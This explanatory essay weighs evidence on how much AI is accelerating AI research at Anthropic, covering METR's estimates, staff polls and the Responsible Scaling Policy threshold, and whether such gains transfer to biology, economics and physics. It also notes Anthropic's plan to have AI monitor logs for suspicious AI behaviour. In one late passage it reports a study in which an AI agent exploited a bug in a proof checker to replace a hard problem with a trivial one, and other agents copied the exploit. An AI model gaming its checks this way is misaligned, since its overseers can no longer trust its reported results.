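Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. But they also described "signs of life" in autonomous work, which METR took to mean that AI could soon make highly significant contributions to training on its own.

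### Why twelvefold productivity doesn't mean twelvefold progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this is double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

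People may also interpret questions about speedup differently. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Kwa (2026) likewise doesn't take Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code to mean eight times as much research. He infers an uplift of more than twofold from it, which some of his colleagues at METR dispute.

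Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain much more strictly. AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff work without AI but do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. The post, from April, called a gain that large very unlikely at the time. Few people answering a Slack poll are likely to have had such a demanding comparison in mind.

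Even a real 12-fold gain on this strict definition would not make progress 12 times faster, and Cotra's argument explains why. AI models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If the two normally contribute equally, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because the contribution from compute doesn't change. Finding better algorithms in turn requires both labour and experiments. In a simple economic model where these matter equally, labour must become nine times as productive for algorithms to improve three times as fast. Under these assumptions,

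overall speed-up = (1 + √*u*) / 2

where *u* is the uplift to labour.

| Uplift to labour | Improvement of algorithms | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.3 times as fast | 1.1 times as fast |
| 4 times | 2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 9 times | 3 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 12 times | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |

Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra gets a required uplift of about 4 to 9. She then raises it to about 10 because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. She is surprised by how well this matches the 12-fold figure from the polls.

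The match is only weak support for METR's estimate, because the estimate is so uncertain. By the formula, a speed-up of 1.3 requires an uplift of about 2.6, and a speed-up of 3 requires 25. Almost any poll answer between 2.6 and 25 would have seemed to confirm METR's result.

An uplift of 10 would also be a very abrupt change. In the spring, when Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the true figure was about 1.6, according to Todd. If Greenblatt's and METR's estimates are both right, AI's help to researchers increased about sixfold in half a year, while the gain that staff reported only tripled. Either AI assistance improved that fast, or Greenblatt's estimate was too low, or METR's is too high.

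### Anthropic's twofold threshold

A doubling also matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for automated research. The company would reach it by building a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helped double the pace of progress, so that one year brought as much as two years would have at the earlier rate.

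As Zinner sets out the second condition, Anthropic must compare its present pace of progress both with the pace it would expect without much help from AI and with its fastest sustained pace before such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration if it continues. The condition applies if Anthropic observes the doubling or *expects* it.

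The company's statements changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August | Research is significantly faster with AI, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| September | Progress has sped up by at least 1.5 times (Claude Opus 5.5 system card) |
| 2 November | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold (share prospectus) |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't meet the threshold, though this is uncertain (system card) |
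| 10 November | The company has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress (revised prospectus) |

Anthropic was closer to the threshold than the August position, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), suggested. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside its main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the risk report that the speed-up was 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't yet crossed the threshold in July.

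The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, so it is probably impossible to tell which month Anthropic reached 2. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that the company had reached it before announcing that it had. The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible because the first is about one model and the second is about models that Anthropic expects to build.

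Expectations can reveal a speed-up earlier than a benchmark trend, which shows one only after the faster research has produced a model. Anthropic has acknowledged noticing an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders are even less able to check a forecast than a measurement. Zinner notes that the prospectus doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, but a week later Zinner could find no separate announcement of the decision.

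Under the policy, a company past the threshold would face closer oversight. Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans to test systematically whether its models are aligned and to publish reports with outside review. It lists stricter measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them on its own.

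### Whether the speed-up is growing

METR sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. It found no convincing evidence that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would hold Anthropic back within the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't tell how close any of them came to being a problem.

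Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's figures don't establish that it compounds, because they compare the average pace in two periods and give little information about how the pace changed within the second one.

Suppose an index used to rise by one point a month. In one possible history, the rate jumped to two points a month in October 2025 and stayed there. In another, it climbed steadily from one point a month to three over the following year. In both, the index gains 24 points by October 2026, twice what it would have gained at the old rate. Halfway through the year, the two histories are only three points apart, which is hard to detect with a handful of models. But if the same patterns continue, the index gains another 24 points in the next year in the first history and 48 in the second.

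The increase in successive estimates since September, from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9, may not favour the second history. The first estimate was a minimum, and METR's confidence interval includes all three, so the increase could be noise.

Surveys also suggest that AI's contribution to people's work is growing, at least outside Anthropic. Respondents to METR's survey of technical workers thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These answers have the usual weaknesses of self-reports. They also imply a smaller percentage gain in the year to March 2027 than in the year before, which suggests that respondents didn't foresee an explosion.

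AI's contribution to research can grow without progress accelerating. Cotra points out that Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate while ideas get harder to find, so AI must help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old pace. If Anthropic is still moving at that pace in late 2027, its AI will probably have become much more useful to researchers, but the feedback loop will not have produced an explosion.

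## From automated AI research to progress in other sciences

An AI that speeds up AI research should help other sciences too, but by very different amounts. The gains should be largest where a computer can check the answer, and smallest where researchers have to wait to see how cells, patients or economies respond. The argument's last step, that AI overtakes the best physicists, biologists and economists, therefore depends on both what AI can learn and how quickly each field can test ideas.

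### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop in AI research needs only the narrow ones, so AI research could accelerate for years while AI's usefulness in other fields grew at its ordinary pace.

To work out whether broad capabilities accelerate too, Cunningham and colleagues consider how much they gain from better algorithms. They call this the passthrough: the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithms improve by 1%. Broad capabilities accelerate without outside help if

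direct effect + loop through narrow capabilities + change in the passthrough > 1.

The last term is the percentage change in the passthrough for each 1% improvement in algorithms. Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2, so AI research is accelerating, and the last is −0.3, which brings the total to 0.9. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by 15%, but the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by 7%.

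Progress in AI research could carry over less to other sciences if AI had enough data to surpass people at improving algorithms but not at practical work. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible, partly because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. They admit that dividing the two kinds of work so sharply is a strong simplification, since mathematics and most coding would probably speed up along with AI research. They can imagine breakthroughs in computational chemistry leading to new materials while messier fields progress slowly.

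### The case for transfer

An AI working only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm with broader uses, such as one that learns from very few examples or one that keeps learning while people use it. Learning from few examples would matter most in sciences with little data. If a field has produced only 500 relevant experiments, a model that needs 100 examples can learn much more from them than one that needs 50,000. Patel's expectation that automated researchers will build more general successors in effect assumes that they will make discoveries like these.

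General training methods have also worked well outside language. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, uses a form of the attention mechanism found in language models. But it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about five decades, and few other problems in biology have so much clean data.

Wang thinks models are already intelligent enough. In the post that Raj quotes, he writes that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He cites December 2024 as a precedent, when OpenAI's o3 began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Models then lacked the context and practical knowledge for most jobs, but within two years they became far better at coding, cybersecurity and working as agents. Wang now expects them to speed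 up research in biology, economics and weapons as well, according to Hindustan Times.

His precedent supports only part of that. A program can run code or confirm that an attack on a computer succeeded, so coding and cybersecurity should be among the fields that improve early. Experimentation, which Wang lists among the remaining gaps, is a large part of laboratory work. That gap could take a long time to close even if it isn't a problem of intelligence.

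The economics blogger Noah Smith offers a different reason for optimism in the Noahpinion post *Superintelligence is already here, today*. He argues that AI is already superintelligent because it combines roughly human-level language and reasoning with a computer's speed and memory. It can read a field's whole literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once. Smith thinks AI may never have much better taste or intuition than the most thoughtful people, but expects it to transform science anyway. He is right that an AI doesn't have to beat scientists at every part of their job to find things they have missed. But if its judgment stays at the human level, choosing among its many ideas could become the slow part of the work.

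### Weak feedback and unwritten skills

Unlike an AI researcher, who can change a training program and run it again, an economist can't rerun a year without a tax cut to see whether the cut raised investment. AI could analyse the existing data far more thoroughly, but more studies of the same recession wouldn't provide evidence from other recessions. Training a model to do economics is also harder. Without a reliable way to score economic theories, a company would have to reward the model for answers that experts like, which might make it better at persuading experts than at economics.

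In physics, AI could very quickly check a theorist's calculation against decades of stored measurements. But a theory that makes predictions only about energies beyond the reach of present particle colliders can't be tested until someone builds a more powerful one.

Much laboratory knowledge is also tacit: people learn it by practice and rarely write it down. An experienced biologist may notice that a dish of cells looks unhealthy without being able to explain why. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biological procedures. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence. The AI group did somewhat better at most individual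 procedures, but these differences were not statistically significant.

The trial used models that are now more than a year old and tested beginners rather than scientists, so it is weak evidence about discovery. It does suggest that a model with extensive knowledge of written biology can still be of limited help to someone doing lab work. Better models, video of the work in progress, or robots that record every movement could change that.

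### A drug from idea to approval

Drug development shows how much of the work in a science has to wait for physical processes. The figures below are made up, but they are realistic for a disease that progresses slowly if AI does all the analysis, planning and paperwork very quickly.

| Stage | Now | With fast AI researchers | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target and design a molecule | 48 months | 12 months | Making the molecule and testing it on cells |
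| Test its safety in animals | 12 months | 9 months | Six months of doses |
| Test its safety in people | 12 months | 9 months | Raising the dose step by step |
| Test whether it works | 24 months | 18 months | Recruiting patients and treating them for a year |
| Confirm this in a large trial | 36 months | 24 months | Recruiting patients and treating them for 18 months |
| Get approval | 12 months | 3 months | Review by a regulator |
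| Total | 12 years | 6 years 3 months | |

The design stage goes four times faster, but the whole process becomes a little less than twice as fast. Thinking a thousand times faster would barely help further, because most of the remaining time goes to making things, recruiting people and observing the drug's effects on them.

AI could still shorten the trials indirectly. If it found a blood test that predicted after three months whether a patient would benefit, and regulators accepted the test, doctors wouldn't need to wait 18 months for the result. Researchers would first have to show that the test was reliable, but they might be able to do that with stored samples from old trials.

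The number of useful drugs can also rise a lot even if each project speeds up only a little. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If better design raised this to five in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. More effective drugs also need smaller trials, because the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. But when one discovery has to build on the results of another, running more projects at once doesn't remove the wait for those results.

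### A century of science in a decade

In the best-known forecast for biology, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He argued that a small number of discoveries, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise that it could edit genes, a delay caused by the lack of an idea rather than by slow experiments.

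Amodei acknowledged that experiments, human institutions and clinical trials would limit the speed-up, so he predicted a tenfold gain rather than a hundredfold one. He expected trials to matter less for very effective treatments, because much of the length and cost of trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. The forecast period starts when "powerful AI" arrives, so the prediction can't be assessed yet.

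In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also argue that AI could bring a century of progress in technology as a whole in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, which compounds to a 50-fold increase over a century. They estimate that AI's research effort grows about 25-fold a year. Once AI contributed as much as people did, that rate would bring total effort to 50 times the human level in about 15 months. Even if AI's contribution only doubled each year, this would take less than six years.

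A shortage of experiments might therefore prevent a century of progress from happening in a decade, though a shortage of thinking seems unlikely to. By the bottleneck formula used earlier for AI research, a process can become ten times faster only if less than a tenth of it keeps its old pace, but about half of the time in the drug example remains. Amodei's tenfold gain is still possible if it comes mainly from better ideas and fewer failures, but it is much harder to defend as a claim about every science.

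### The evidence so far

Recent discoveries outside mathematics are hard to credit to AI. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). But a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

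Claude may have supplied a decisive idea or repeated an unpublished one. To settle the dispute, an outsider would need to know what the group had told Claude and which of Claude's proposals the group hadn't considered. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof led to a similar dispute, but people could at least check that proof without knowing where its ideas came from.

A controlled study would be more informative than any single discovery, but the most famous one is unusable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that researchers at a large company discovered 44% more materials with an AI tool. In May 2025, MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. No comparable study seems to have replaced it, so nobody has a reliable estimate of how much AI raises the output of working scientists.

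### Google DeepMind's routes to superintelligence

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, examine how AI might continue to improve after it reaches the human level. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, including its co-founder Shane Legg. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as a median person at most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. An AI that equalled the best expert in every field, as in Patel's forecast, would fall between AGI and ASI.

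They describe four routes from AGI to ASI that could operate together: more computing power, new methods, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and recursive improvement. The third route doesn't require any single AI to be exceptionally capable, because a group could solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, as a research institute can.

Genewein and colleagues also count more than better code as recursive improvement. AI systems can write papers, proofs and software that later systems build on. They can also specialise, which frees resources for further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein couldn't have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm and hunt to survive, even with every textbook available.

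They expect AI to spread through science even if the best models stop improving. By their conservative estimate, the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford a search like the one that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Cheaper computing wouldn't reduce the cost of a clinical trial as much.

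Their list of possible frictions includes several that also limit AI research:

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data run short | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips or energy can't keep growing | Revenue from AI and greater efficiency |
| Current methods | Neural networks turn out to be insufficient | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
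| Harder research | The easy ideas run out | More and better AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI can't form concepts that people don't already have | Groups of AI systems, or learning from raw data |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above the human level | Tests and feedback produced with AI's help |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

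The abstraction barrier matters most for other sciences. Alexander Lerchner, one of the co-authors, proposes that a system trained mainly on human writing inherits people's concepts and can't discover fundamentally new ones. To overcome this, an AI might need to learn directly from measurements and test its concepts against the physical world. It could propose laws quickly, but confirming them would take as long as the chemical or biological processes involved. The hypothesis is contested, and the Riemann proof gives some reason to doubt that models only recombine ideas in obvious ways. Even if Lerchner is wrong about concepts, experiments would still limit how fast an AI could confirm new laws.

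Evaluation could be a problem even in fields with automatic checking. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Davide Paglieri and others in which AI agents proved theorems at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied it. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. A biology laboratory that rewarded agents for a high score in a simulation could have the same problem, and might discover it only after months of real experiments.

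Genewein and colleagues are less worried about research getting harder. They argue that even where progress comes to need 18 times as many researchers, as it did in chip research, a company could start the extra AI researchers within hours or weeks. They add that this applies only to the thinking involved in research. They leave open how much each friction matters and conclude that nobody can rule out continued acceleration.

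### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as a normal technology like electricity and the internet, so its effects could still be large. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that there are so many bottlenecks between a capable AI and a changed economy that the transformation will take decades. Electricity is a good precedent. American factories took about forty years to gain much from it because owners had to reorganise them around electric motors.

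Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, Smith discusses two explanations for the modest effects of powerful AI. If regulation and other frictions are responsible, the benefits should grow as people remove those frictions, but the benefits may stay modest if extra intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

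Narayanan applies the same reasoning to research. In his reply to Anthropic's figures on automated work, he recalls that people expected a huge increase in software once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have reached that point, but they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects that AI will take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, and that people will keep doing the work between those tasks.

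He also warns of a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and their ideas converge. The paradox is a good reason not to measure progress by counting papers, but it is less convincing as a forecast of AI's effect on science, because a reliable way to test ideas with few resources could help a field more than similar ideas hurt it.

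In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan argued that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Electrical generators did not design better generators, so the history of electricity can't show that the feedback loop will fail.

AI could also surpass experts while its discoveries are adopted slowly. A proof is complete once somebody has checked it, even if nobody uses it for fifty years, but a new drug helps no one until factories make it and doctors prescribe it. Discovery and adoption are harder to separate in laboratory sciences, because researchers need equipment, permits and volunteers to make the discovery. An AI company could avoid some of the delay by building its own automated laboratories, but its drugs would still need patients willing to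 take them for 18 months.
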